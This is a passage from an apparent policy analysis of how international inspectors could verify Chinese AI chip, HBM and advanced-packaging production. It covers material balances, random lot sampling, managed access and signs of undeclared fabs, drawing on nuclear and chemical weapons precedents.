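CXMT has far more DRAM capacity than it uses for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect its total DRAM capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and HBM to use less than 9 per cent of that. Patel and colleagues calculate that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers.

To move a line to HBM, CXMT would switch to the masks for an HBM die and add machines to etch and fill the vias. Most of the other equipment in the fab could stay the same, so counting lithography scanners would reveal little about how much HBM a plant made. The stacking equipment can be in another building or belong to another company. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues thought CXMT had not yet installed the tools for a large conversion but would inevitably do so. CXMT could still buy advanced via equipment from Japanese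 suppliers, and it could use older, slower bonding machines in place of restricted ones.

Sales of ordinary memory might offer a clue to CXMT's HBM output, because each wafer moved to HBM means less DDR or LPDDR, but normal growth could mask the loss. Moving 30,000 wafers out of 350,000 would cut ordinary output by about 9 per cent, while CXMT's shipments, measured in bits, grew by 11 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

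Inspectors would learn more by following wafers and dies through the later steps. DIGITIMES reported that CXMT was building a packaging plant in Shanghai, and Patel and colleagues say JCET and Tongfu are adding capacity to form vias and stack dies from CXMT's wafers. Two packaging and test companies also operate beside CXMT's main plant in Hefei, and one, Xinfeng, gets more than 99 per cent of its revenue from CXMT. A declaration covering only CXMT's own sites could therefore be correct even if it omitted every finished stack.

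Dies meant for stacking are easy to tell from most DDR and LPDDR dies, which have no through-silicon vias, so a microscope or X-ray image of a sample would show which kind a batch contains. Counting base dies would give a separate count of stacks, because each stack needs exactly one. DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had transferred its base-die technology to outside manufacturers, including Nexchip, a contract chipmaker backed by the Hefei authorities. If Nexchip makes the base dies, the number in its delivery records should match the number of stacks CXMT started.

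Inspectors with access to all the bonding machines and their logs could also count die placements and compare them with the number of good dies declared. In the worked example, 30,000 wafers supply enough good dies for about 760,000 stacks a month, and building them takes about 6.1 million die placements. If CXMT falsely declared a die yield of 25 per cent instead of 35, the declared dies would account for only 4.3 million of those placements.

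They would also need to know which bonding method the plant used, because it affects how fast the machines can work. Chen and Li report in *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* that CXMT plans to melt all the solder in a stack in one heating step and then fill the gaps with resin. Wang and colleagues think CXMT may instead be using the main alternative, which presses and heats the dies one layer at a time and occupies each bonder for longer.

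A plant could label a working stack as scrap at the final test, and neither placement logs nor base-die deliveries would expose this. Inspectors could retest a random sample of the rejects and watch the plant destroy the rest. A plant running 30,000 wafers a month at a 70 per cent stacking yield would have to account for about 228,000 rejected stacks every month.

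## Declaring advanced packaging at JCET, Tongfu and in-house lines

The HBM check covers only accelerators with Chinese memory, about 16 per cent of the Ascends that Epoch AI estimates for 2026. A count at the packaging plants could also cover the rest, including the 910Cs that Huawei builds from TSMC dies and stockpiled Samsung memory. Those chips must still be packaged, even though they never appear in SMIC's or CXMT's output.

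Packaging also makes counting simpler, because a finished package is a single object that a person can count and mark without estimating yield.

Packages differ in computing capacity, though. Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies, more dies in each package, or both. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which Chinese designers combine smaller dies with advanced packaging to get reasonable yields and large volumes. If a state declared a million packages in 2026 and another million in 2028, the second million could provide four times as much computing capacity. This is another reason for a declaration to give the number and size of the logic dies in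 each package.

### How a plant builds an AI chip package

Ordinary assembly mounts a die on a substrate, a small board of resin and copper that connects the die to the main circuit board. Phone processors use a more elaborate version. Ahmad and Wagner found that in the Kirin 9030, the memory package sits above the processor, with organic wiring layers between them and no silicon interposer.

AI chips with HBM need 2.5D packaging, which places the dies side by side on an interposer. The steps below broadly follow SJ Semiconductor's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of a packaging firm in the eastern city of Jiangyin:

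1. A tester finds the working logic dies on each wafer.
2. Machines like those in a fab plate tiny metal bumps onto the wafer. SJ can space them 20 micrometres apart and put hundreds of thousands on one chip.
3. The plant makes interposers on separate wafers, adding wiring and through-silicon vias like those in HBM.
4. A bonding machine places the good logic dies and the HBM stacks on the interposer.
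5. The plant mounts the interposer on a substrate.
6. A second tester runs the finished chip under power.

The last step could help inspectors recognise an AI packaging line. SJ is developing test equipment for chips that draw 500 and 1,200 watts, while a phone chip draws perhaps 10.

3D stacking puts dies on top of one another, as in HBM. Stacked logic dies can also use solder bumps, but the densest connections require hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies without solder.

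Company labels don't follow these distinctions. SJ sells a phone package as "3D Package" and calls its stacked dies "3DIC".

| Package type | How it connects the dies | Main use | Stage at SJ in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3D Package" | Tall copper pillars and organic wiring | Phones, watches, antennas | Volume production or verified, depending on the version |
| 2.5D, silicon interposer | A slab of silicon under all the dies | AI accelerators | Large-scale production |
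| 2.5D, organic interposer | Organic wiring layers | AI accelerators | Small-scale trial production |
| 2.5D, silicon bridge | Small pieces of silicon linking neighbouring dies | Larger AI accelerators | Process verified |
| 3DIC with bumps | Vertical connections through bumps | Stacked chips for AI and other uses | Large-scale production |
| 3DIC with hybrid bonding | Copper pads joined directly | Stacked high-performance chips | Process verified |

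If a treaty defined an AI chip package as one with a silicon interposer, it would miss the organic and bridge versions. If it required HBM, it would probably miss the 950PR, which makes up half of the 2026 total. A definition based on the logic dies in the package would avoid both problems.

### Who packages China's AI chips

SJ Semiconductor is the most important 2.5D packaging firm that has published figures. SMIC and JCET founded it in 2014. SMIC sold its stake in 2021 but still works closely with SJ, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). The research firm Gartner ranked SJ only fourth by size among China's packaging and testing companies in 2024. But SJ had about 85 per cent of mainland 2.5D packaging revenue that year, according to its draft listing prospectus, cited by the brokerage analysts 陈 and 李 in *核心新股周巡礼系列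 9* (2025).

| Company | Known role |
|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor | 2.5D packaging at scale, stacked dies, phone packages |
| JCET | Increasing production of its own multi-die packages for AI; some HBM steps for CXMT's wafers |
| Tongfu | Multi-die packaging experience from work with the American chip designer AMD; some HBM steps for CXMT's wafers |
| Huatian | Long-established assembly firm; its share of AI work is unclear |
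| Silicon Integrity Semiconductor | Newcomer, founded in 2020, that offers 2.5D and stacked packages |
| Lines run by or for Huawei | Extent unclear |

The 85 per cent share suggests that inspectors could have learned most of what they needed from one company in 2024, but that is becoming less true. TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026) relays a Chinese report of growing competition from JCET and Tongfu. Silicon Integrity is still small, with revenue of 475 million yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Bamboo Works' *Semiconductor firm Silicon Integrity Semiconductor applies for HK listing*. SJ's was almost seven times as large.

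Market shares probably also leave out in-house work, because a line that Huawei ran for itself would have no outside sales. Huawei has no listing prospectus to check either. Epoch AI describes packaging as work done by Huawei's manufacturing partners, but Huawei has already helped set up several fabs and could do the same for packaging. A declaration should cover every site that does advanced packaging, including sites owned by chip designers and fabs.

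SJ's prospectus does give planned capacity. One project, costing 8.4 billion yuan, would add 16,000 wafers a month for 2.5D and "3D Package" work, and another would add 4,000 for stacked dies. SJ has since started building two more plants, a 9.8 billion yuan one in Jiangyin in May 2026 and a 10 billion yuan one for stacked dies in Shanghai in June.

The number of packages that the 16,000 wafers a month could supply depends on package size. The Ascend 950DT has about 800 square millimetres of logic and four HBM stacks of roughly 110 square millimetres each. With gaps and other parts, its interposer might measure 1,500 square millimetres, so about 30 would fit on a wafer. About 300 phone packages of 200 square millimetres each would fit on the same wafer. The project could therefore supply about 480,000 accelerator packages or 4.8 million phone packages a month.

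At an 80 per cent packaging yield, 16,000 wafers a month would be enough for 4.6 million accelerators a year, three times Epoch AI's estimate of total Ascend production in 2026. Packaging capacity is therefore a poor guide to the limit on Chinese output, since memory would run out first. So much capacity also makes a small diversion hard to notice, because packaging 100,000 hidden accelerators a year would take about 350 wafers a month, or 2 per cent of the new capacity.

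Still, an ordinary assembly workshop could not easily do advanced packaging. SJ Semiconductor says the work needs levels of cleanliness, precision and automation closer to a wafer fab's than to traditional packaging's. Inspectors looking for undeclared sites could therefore skip many of China's simpler assembly plants.

### Can SJ's accounts isolate AI chips?

SJ had revenue of 3.41 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Multi-die packaging brought in about 1.83 billion yuan of that, or 53.66 per cent. This segment includes AI accelerators, but also the "3D Package" products for phones and antennas. The management discussion in the half-year report has no further breakdown of the segment, no wafer or package counts, and no customer names.

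Converting the revenue into a number of packages requires a price per package. SJ's customers supply the wafers and pay a processing fee, so its revenue excludes most of the value of the silicon. The half-year report cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that packaging and the related testing add nearly as much value to a mainstream AI chip as advanced wafer manufacturing does. In the earlier examples, a $10,000 wafer supplied logic for 25 accelerators, or $400 each. If SJ also charged $400 per accelerator, the segment's revenue would correspond to about 660,000 accelerators in six months, and at $200 it would correspond to 1.3 million. If half the revenue came from phone products, both numbers would halve.

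So even if the price is known to within a factor of two, the accounts fit anything from about 330,000 to 1.3 million accelerators in half a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for the full year would put SJ's output at 750,000 per half if Huawei spread production evenly and SJ packaged every chip.

Sales to SJ's largest customer can't narrow this range either. TrendForce reports that an unnamed "customer A" provided 74.40 per cent of revenue, or about 2.36 billion yuan, in the first half of 2025. But the whole multi-die segment brought in only 1.78 billion yuan then. Customer A must have spent at least 580 million yuan on other services, such as bumping and wafer tests, so its total spending doesn't measure its purchases of AI packages.

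Growth in the segment is more informative. Its revenue rose only 2.6 per cent from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while Epoch AI expects Ascend production to nearly double over the full year. Both could be right, because Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter and the 950PR may need a cheaper package. Huawei may also have given work to other firms or to its own lines, or the Ascend estimate may be too high. Counts by customer and product would help distinguish these explanations, and SJ must have them to bill its customers.

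### What sales of packaging tools add

Equipment sales might reveal packaging capacity that no company has announced. But many of the tools are outside American export controls, which reduces the paperwork available to governments. Epoch AI lists eight steps in the process for stacking dies with hybrid bonding:

| Step | US export controls |
|---|---|
| Filling through-silicon vias | Yes |
| Etching the vias | Partial: they cover the American supplier Lam Research but not Japan's Tokyo Electron |
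| Thinning the wafer | Limited |
| Cutting wafers into dies | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | No |
| Bonding wafer to wafer | No |
| Bonding dies to a wafer | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | No |

These categories apply to tools, but whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the buyer. SJ, for example, has been on the Entity List since December 2020. An unlisted packaging firm could buy many of the same machines without leaving a licence record.

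The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of machines for hybrid bonding of dies to wafers, reports its sales to China every quarter. According to Epoch AI, China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. If Besi's total quarterly sales had stayed constant, its sales to China would have risen by two thirds. Chinese purchases probably did grow, because if they had stayed flat, Besi's total sales would have had to fall by 40 per cent to produce the same change. A fall that large seems unlikely, since fourth-quarter orders reached a record €250 million, more than double the figure a year earlier.

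This is weak evidence about AI chips. The percentage covers all of Besi's sales, and Besi also makes conventional bonding machines. The order figures, including the further doubling in unit orders for hybrid bonders in the first quarter of 2026, are worldwide totals. A few customers taking delivery at once can also distort a single quarter. More importantly, Huawei doesn't plan to stack logic dies in an Ascend until 2030, so a hybrid bonder bought in 2025 was probably for development work or other kinds of chip.

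Some of the relevant tools don't appear in Besi's figures. The Austrian firm EV Group makes the wafer-to-wafer bonders that Epoch AI considers most important for Huawei's stacking plans, but it is private and publishes no accounts. Chinese suppliers are also entering the market. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and SJ is testing domestic equipment for its own lines. Tool sales can help inspectors decide which companies to ask about, but inspectors can't use them to calculate how many packages were made.

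### How LogicFolding would change the count

LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting one block of logic across two or more dies and bonding them face to face. Ahmad and Wagner compare the bond to an extra layer of wiring. Some signals cross the bond vertically instead of travelling along the die, which shortens the slowest paths. Huawei reports that its first folded phone processor, planned for the Mate 90 in 2026, has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41 per cent less power. The first folded Ascend, the 990, is due in 2030.

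The density gain comes from counting the transistors in both layers against the area of one. SMIC still has to make two pieces of silicon on a 5- to 7-nanometre-class process. If a declaration counted each folded stack as one logic die, it would report half the dies SMIC made. The declaration form would need to give the number of active layers and the total area of logic silicon, not just the chip's footprint.

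The bonding method would matter even more, because it affects how many chips a wafer can supply. In die-to-wafer bonding, the plant selects dies that have passed their tests. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, it joins two whole wafers before cutting them, so a good die often ends up attached to a bad one. In Epoch AI's example, phone dies have a 70 per cent yield, so only about half of the two-die stacks made this way would work.

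For a 400-square-millimetre die with the 35 per cent yield of the earlier example, the difference is larger:

| Two wafers with 143 candidate dies each | Die-to-wafer | Wafer-to-wafer |
|---|---|---|
| How the plant pairs dies | Good with good | By position on the wafer |
| Chance that both dies in a pair work | 100% | 12% |
| Working stacks, before bonding losses | 50 | 18 |

A state that claimed to use wafer-to-wafer bonding but used the other method could hide 32 of the 50 stacks from each pair of wafers without changing the wafer count. The two methods need different machines, so inspectors with access to the bonding line could check the claim. That line might be at SMIC, a packaging firm or Huawei. The declaration would have to record wafers entering and leaving it. Without that record, the stock balance would appear to be missing a wafer each time two wafers were bonded into one pair.

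Huawei also wants to bond memory directly above or below the logic. Such a chip might contain no separate HBM stacks, so the memory check would have to count something else, such as memory dies or gigabytes. Phones should again provide some warning, because Huawei plans several generations of folded phone processors before the first folded Ascend.

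## How inspectors could test a declared fab

When a state declares a fab and reports how many wafers it finished in the last quarter, inspectors know where the fab is and need to check the reported number. (The next section covers undeclared plants.) Their methods could range from a one-day visit to a permanent office on the site. More intrusive methods are harder to cheat, but they also reveal more about the plant's technology.

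The examples below use an imaginary fab that starts 10,000 12-inch wafers a month on a 7-nanometre-class process and takes three months to finish each one.

### A visit and a design check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites chemical weapons inspections as a precedent. Inspectors tour the chemical plant, draw up a detailed plan, make physical checks and review the records. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a fab's floor area and number of lithography machines could set an upper limit on its output.

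That limit is loose. Eight scanners running around the clock could handle about 15,800 wafers a month at the 165 exposures an hour and 60 exposures per wafer that Patel and colleagues assumed, so a declaration of either 10,000 or 15,000 would pass. If N+3 needs 80 exposures per wafer, the limit falls to about 11,900, so inspectors also need to know how many exposures the process requires.

Wasil and colleagues write that finding an EUV machine would make it relatively easy to tell what kind of chips a plant could make. This doesn't help at SMIC, because its DUV scanners can print both advanced chips and much older designs.

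Inspectors can get closer to the true figure by counting the wafers in the line. If a fab declares 10,000 wafer starts a month and each wafer takes three months to finish, about 30,000 should be in process on any day. A count of 45,000 would mean the fab was starting more wafers than it declared or taking longer to finish them, and the dates on a sample of wafers would show which. Because processing time varies from wafer to wafer, this test would probably catch a fab that hid a third of its output, but not one that hid a few per cent.

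A fab that declared a false figure would have to hide machines or half-made wafers to pass a visit, and its building plans would have to match what inspectors saw. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests borrowing design information verification, a nuclear method in which inspectors compare the plans with the building and look for secret rooms. Baker also notes that states with the IAEA's stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, admit inspectors with two hours' notice instead of 24. Two hours would give a fab very little time to remove thousands of wafers from a clean room without spoiling them.

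A visitor from a rival company would learn the fab's layout, the make and number of its machines, and perhaps which step limits output. Governments that enforce export controls would want the same information, a problem that a later section discusses.

### Reconciling the records

Fabs move wafers in lots of up to 25, each lot in a closed carrier. Software records each lot's progress through hundreds of steps, and the machines keep their own logs. Inspectors can compare these records with one another and with documents from outside the plant.

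| Record | What inspectors learn | What a rival could learn | What a false entry has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | How many blank wafers entered the line | Production plans | Purchases and stocks of blank wafers |
| Lot histories | Each lot's route, with times and wafer counts | The order of the process steps | The logs of every machine on the route |
| Tool logs | How many wafers each machine processed | Machine settings, speeds and breakdowns | Lot histories, power use and service records |
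| Mask use | How many exposures each product received | The product mix and number of layers | Scanner logs |
| Scrap | Where and why wafers left the line | Weak points in the process | The discarded wafers |
| Shipments | How many finished wafers left, and for whom | Customers and volumes | Receipts at the test or packaging plant |

Mask records are especially useful in a fab that makes several products, because each mask carries one layer of a particular design. They would help inspectors distinguish AI chips from phone chips made on the same machines.

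How hard these records are to fake depends on the lie. Suppose the fab claims it scrapped 1,000 wafers halfway through the process but finishes them instead. At 60 exposures per finished wafer, the scanners would log about 30,000 exposures after the wafers were supposedly scrapped. To hide this, the fab would have to delete those entries and the matching ones from its etching, deposition and measuring machines, then explain about 180 hours of apparently idle scanner time.

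Inspectors who compared only totals would probably miss this. The missing exposures are 1.7 per cent of the 1.8 million the fab needs in a quarter, and fabs routinely repeat some exposures that come out badly. Matching individual wafers across the records would be much more effective. Even then, a determined state could write software to produce a second, consistent set of records.

An easier lie is to claim that the 1,000 wafers went through every step and failed the last inspection. The fab wouldn't need to falsify any machine logs, because the wafers did pass through the machines. To catch this, inspectors have to look for the scrapped wafers.

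### A material balance for wafers

Nuclear inspectors use a material balance to find out whether anything is missing. The equation in the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* is:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the opening stock (PB) plus everything added (X), minus everything removed (Y) and minus the closing stock (PE). PB and PE come from physical counts. In a fab, X is the number of wafers started, and Y is the number of finished wafers sent out plus the number scrapped.

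In this example, the imaginary fab secretly diverts 1,000 finished wafers in one quarter and adds them to its scrap figure:

| Wafers in the quarter | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| In the line at the start | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Started | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Finished and sent for testing | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Scrapped | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Secretly diverted | 0 | 1,000 |
| In the line at the end | 31,000 | 31,000 |

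The declared figures balance: 30,000 + 30,000 − 29,000 − 31,000 = 0. But if inspectors count the scrap and find only 1,000 wafers, Y falls from 29,000 to 28,000 and 1,000 wafers are unaccounted for. At the yields in the earlier worked example, those wafers contain 50,000 good dies the size of the Ascend 950's, enough for about 20,000 working accelerators after packaging losses.

Wafers suit this method better than most nuclear material does because they can be counted. When a plant handles material in bulk, the Department of Energy expects some imbalance because of measurement errors. For countable items, the imbalance should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. Inspectors can easily account for broken wafers by weight. A standard 12-inch wafer weighs about 128 grams, so the fragments of 100 wafers should weigh nearly 13 kilograms.

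The fab would therefore have to keep its scrap in a sealed store until inspectors had counted it. It could try to fill the store with blank or partly processed wafers, which cost far less than finished ones. Inspectors could check the serial number etched into each wafer and cut up a few to see whether their layers matched the recorded point of failure. Faking late-stage scrap convincingly would take almost as much machine time as real production. Inspectors would also need a line in the balance for wafers that the fab strips and reuses as test pieces, since the fab could record diverted wafers as reused instead of scrapped.

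The wafer balance can't expose good dies recorded as rejects, so inspectors would need to draw up a separate balance for dies and retest some of the rejects.

### Choosing lots at random

The imaginary fab starts 1,200 lots a quarter, too many for inspectors to trace every wafer by hand. They can choose some at random instead. If a fraction f of the lots have false records and inspectors examine n lots, the chance of finding at least one false lot is:

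P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

(1 − f)^n is the chance that all the sampled lots were declared truthfully. If 5 per cent of lots are falsely declared, a sample of 60 has a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent, chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 per cent are false, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 lots to reach 95 per cent. The formula slightly understates these chances because inspectors would not pick the same lot twice.

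In the scrap example, the 1,000 diverted wafers could come from 40 whole lots, which is 3.3 per cent of all lots. A sample of 60 lots would then have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of the 40.

This calculation assumes that the list of lots is complete. If the fab leaves a lot off the list, inspectors can't choose it, however many others they examine. They would have to look for it in the machine logs or among the carriers on the factory floor.

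It also assumes that inspectors recognise every false lot they examine. If they recognise only a share r, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − r × f)^n. If f is 5 per cent and r is one half, examining 60 lots gives a 78 per cent chance instead of 95 per cent. If r is one tenth, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

A careful cheat would divert one wafer from each of 1,000 lots instead of diverting 40 whole lots. Nearly every lot in the sample would then have a false record, but each record would show only one extra scrapped wafer, which is unremarkable. If inspectors recognised one in 50 of these false records, their chance of catching the fab would fall from 87 to about 64 per cent. Counting all the scrap would still expose the shortage, so sampling should supplement the balance.

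The fab must not know in advance what inspectors will sample. Baker recommends random timing and short notice, and describes a similar procedure for chips in data centres and stores, in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random and the operator has to produce the matching chips. Sites would also have to hold chips for a minimum time, so that an operator could not always claim to have just shipped the requested ones. A fab could hold finished lots in the same way. But ordinary serial numbers can be forged, and Scher and Thiergart do not consider them robust against a determined state. Inspectors would need seals or physical features that the fab could not copy.

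### What old records proved in South Africa

Inspectors may also have to check output from before an agreement began. The closest precedent is South Africa, which had enriched uranium for years outside international safeguards. According to the verification research group VERTIC (2021), this is the only case in which anyone has tried in practice to verify how much fissile material such a programme had made.

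South Africa signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991, and an IAEA team began inspections that November. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who all worked on IAEA safeguards, wrote in the agency's bulletin in 1995 that the team compared operating and accounting records from the period, measured the nuclear material, and took several months to check the correctness of the declaration.

South Africa first offered the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant. The IAEA team welcomed them but considered them insufficient. South Africa also gave the team access to every site it asked to visit and supplied a summary of past production and transfers.

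Inspectors could not use a material balance to estimate how much highly enriched uranium (HEU) South Africa had produced. In *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, a video from the US government laboratory PNNL, a former inspector explains that almost all the material had ended up in the tails, the depleted uranium left after enrichment, which the operators had hauled away because they thought it was worthless. The team instead estimated production from 15 years of detailed operating records, which the plant had kept against its own rules. According to PNNL, the IAEA asked the FBI and agencies in other countries to date some of the papers, and they all confirmed the dates.

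In March 1993 President de Klerk revealed that South Africa had run a programme to build seven nuclear weapons and had since dismantled it. The IAEA added weapons experts to its inspection team. The Belfer Center's *Verifying Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* recounts that by September 1993, 22 months after the first inspection, the agency had concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount. This finding left room for some error because it was based on an estimate of what the plant could have made. The agency was still checking whether South Africa had declared all its low-enriched uranium.

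Scrap wafers could pose the same problem as the tails, because a fab has little reason to keep them. An agreement would have to require fabs to store scrap from its first day. For earlier production, inspectors would have to rely on records.

Those records would be harder to authenticate than South Africa's because they are digital, so there is no paper for a laboratory to date. The fab could instead give inspectors an encrypted copy every day and keep the key. If a dispute arose, the fab would unlock the copy for the relevant day, and inspectors could check whether anyone had since changed the records. This would not help with false entries made on the day or with production from before the fab began handing over copies.

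South Africa had also given up its weapons and was cooperating with inspectors. A fab that was still hiding output would be less helpful.

### Counting at the exits

Inspectors can test the shipment records by counting what leaves the plant. The 1987 missile treaty allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors at the gates only needed to check vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile. The 1,000 diverted wafers in the example weigh about 128 kilograms without their boxes and would fit in a van. Inspectors at a fab would have to check every vehicle and probably people's bags.

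The fab could make inspection easier by sending all wafers through one door. Inspectors could use an X-ray to count the wafers in a box without opening it, and a quick look at one wafer would show the size of its dies. The Ascend 950's dies are easy to tell from phone processors a third as large. Inspectors could then seal the box and have colleagues check the seal at the packaging plant.

A fab's operator would probably find exit counts easier to accept than an examination of its machine logs, because a rival who saw the counts would learn how much the fab ships and to whom, but almost nothing about the process.

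To cheat, the fab would have to move wafers out through an unwatched exit, such as a passage to a neighbouring building, or label them falsely, for example as scrap or as samples for an equipment supplier. The design check should find any such passage. Inspectors would also have to count scrap and samples at the door and check that the number of wafers leaving agrees with the material balance.

### Sealed cameras and instruments

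Cameras can monitor the scrap store and the shipping door when inspectors are away. Nuclear inspectors already combine seals and cameras with accounting, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*. They use seals and cameras to keep track of the material between counts, and accounting to establish how much there is.

Inspectors could also put cameras where wafer carriers enter the scanners. A camera can count carriers but may not show how many wafers each one holds, so inspectors would still need the lot histories. Baker suggests installing instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supplies to monitor production levels. A sealed counter on each scanner would record exposures independently of the fab.

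Anyone trying to fool this system would have to tamper with the cameras or counters, then make the lot histories match the altered footage and counts. Inspectors should therefore install their own equipment in cases that show whether they have been opened. The fab would want to check this equipment for hidden transmitters.

A competitor could learn more from cameras in some parts of a fab than in others. Footage of a scrap store would be nearly worthless, but footage from the scanner area would show how busy each machine was, how often it broke down and how the fab routed its lots.

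### A permanent presence

Inspectors who live near the plant can choose a wafer lot on any day, follow it through the line and watch the fab destroy its scrap. Wasil and colleagues list this kind of continuous monitoring as an option for fabs. Fabs run day and night, so keeping one post staffed would take at least five inspectors working 40 hours a week.

Inspectors could also talk to staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers interviews and whistleblower programmes for checking how states use AI chips. It describes both as relatively simple and as having precedents, but says it is unclear how well they work. Interviews depend on how well people can lie, and whistleblowing depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are. The same would apply in a fab, where relabelling scrap might need only a few people, but keeping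 a second set of records for a whole production line would need many more.

Keeping inspectors at the fab permanently would make cheating hardest, since the fab would have to keep its false records consistent in real time without knowing which lot inspectors would ask for next. It would also reveal the most, because over months inspectors could learn how fast yields were improving, which machines caused trouble and which engineers fixed them, even without being given any process documents.

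### How feasible the published proposals consider this

Researchers recommend tracking chip production more often than inspecting fabs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that six include production tracking and three include fab inspections.

Scher and Thiergart give inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, including inventory audits, their top feasibility rating, "High", which means that they know of no major technological hurdle. They estimate that states could design and implement these measures in less than a year. They rate tracking raw materials and parts "Medium" and estimate that it would take one to three years. The time estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have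 low confidence in most of the ratings.

The rating is reasonable for the technology, since cameras, seals and record checks all exist. It is less convincing as a forecast for SMIC because it excludes the political obstacles by assumption. Inspectors would also have to learn to read each fab's records, and a year might not be long enough to agree on which records they could see.

Koopmanschap and Barten also think that tracking new chips from the fab to a monitored data centre would be technically sufficient today. They would halt production at any fab that could not be tracked, as would Scher and colleagues. Both proposals rely on a narrow global supply chain, which makes them less convincing for China. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

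Other proposals differ in what inspectors would verify. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests checking that a fab stays below a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. The registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would collect production volumes, technical specifications and sales records from fabs, which inspectors could compare with the plant's records. Baker explains in more detail how to catch under-reporting by combining instruments on the machines with checks on purchases and exits. He presents this as an illustration of what would be possible, not a policy recommendation.

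### Protecting process secrets

The most obvious objection to inspections is that inspectors could steal the fab's manufacturing process. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a general trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance will make it less secure. They consider this the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

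Teardowns have already revealed some of SMIC's secrets, including the N+3 mask set. If inspectors learned the number of exposures per wafer, they would know little more than a competitor could learn by buying a teardown. But a finished chip does not reveal the exact machine settings, the yield or the failed experiments behind a process, and knowing these could save a rival years of work.

The usual compromise is managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but must still let them answer their question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection. If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

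A fab could cover its control screens and replace process recipe names with codes. Inspectors would see the lot number, machine, time and wafer count, but not the temperature or gas mixture. They could read the records on site without taking copies. Scher and colleagues suggest more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive data centres, and a fab might ask for the same.

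Software could further limit what a fab reveals to inspectors. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre that can analyse AI workloads without revealing them. A much smaller version could compare a fab's lot histories with its machine logs and report only the mismatches. It would catch careless falsification, but a fab could pass by giving it matching false records, so inspectors would still have to count some wafers themselves.

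Anything the host conceals from inspectors can also hide a violation. If the recipe names are in code, the fab could label a batch of accelerators as phone chips, and inspectors would need to see the wafers to notice. The test fails if the host hides how many scanners the fab has or how fast they run, because inspectors need both numbers to calculate an upper limit on the fab's output.

Yield is the hardest figure to check under managed access. Inspectors could choose some rejected dies and watch the plant retest them, seeing only whether each one passed. But the plant would control the test program and could set it to fail good dies. To rule that out, inspectors would have to examine the program, which contains details of how the chip works. For an Ascend chip, those details belong to Huawei, so inspectors would need Huawei's consent as well as SMIC's.

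## What undeclared production lines and stocks might look like

A state could pass every test at its declared fabs and still leave chips out of its declaration. The omission could take five forms, and inspectors would need different evidence for each. The cases below show what outsiders missed and for how long. None broke a reporting duty, though some broke export rules.

| What the declaration omits | Closest known case | Evidence that could reveal it |
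|---|---|---|
| A separate fab | Huawei-linked fabs, Hua Hong's Fab 8a | Construction, tool deliveries, staff |
| An advanced line in a fab declared for older chips | Hua Hong's Fab 6 | Wafers on the line, customers' designs |
| Part of a declared line's output | Dispute about SMIC's yield | Scrap counts, retests of rejected dies |
| Chips made abroad for a front company | TSMC dies ordered by Sophgo | The maker's sales records, teardowns |
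| Dies, memory or chips in store | Foreign parts held by Huawei | Sellers' records, stock counts |

### Separate fabs

The best-documented candidates are the fabs linked to Huawei. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) calculate that the network spent $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, 27 per cent more than in 2023 and up from almost nothing in 2022. By those figures, it bought about $13 billion of foreign tools across 2023 and 2024.

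Bloomberg reported on the network in 2023. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added three firms: SiEn in Qingdao, the memory maker SwaySure, and Pengxinxu in Shenzhen, also known as Pensun. The bureau cited a significant risk that they would help Huawei support China's goal of making advanced chips at home. The same package tightened the rules for PengXinWei, which was already on the list, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

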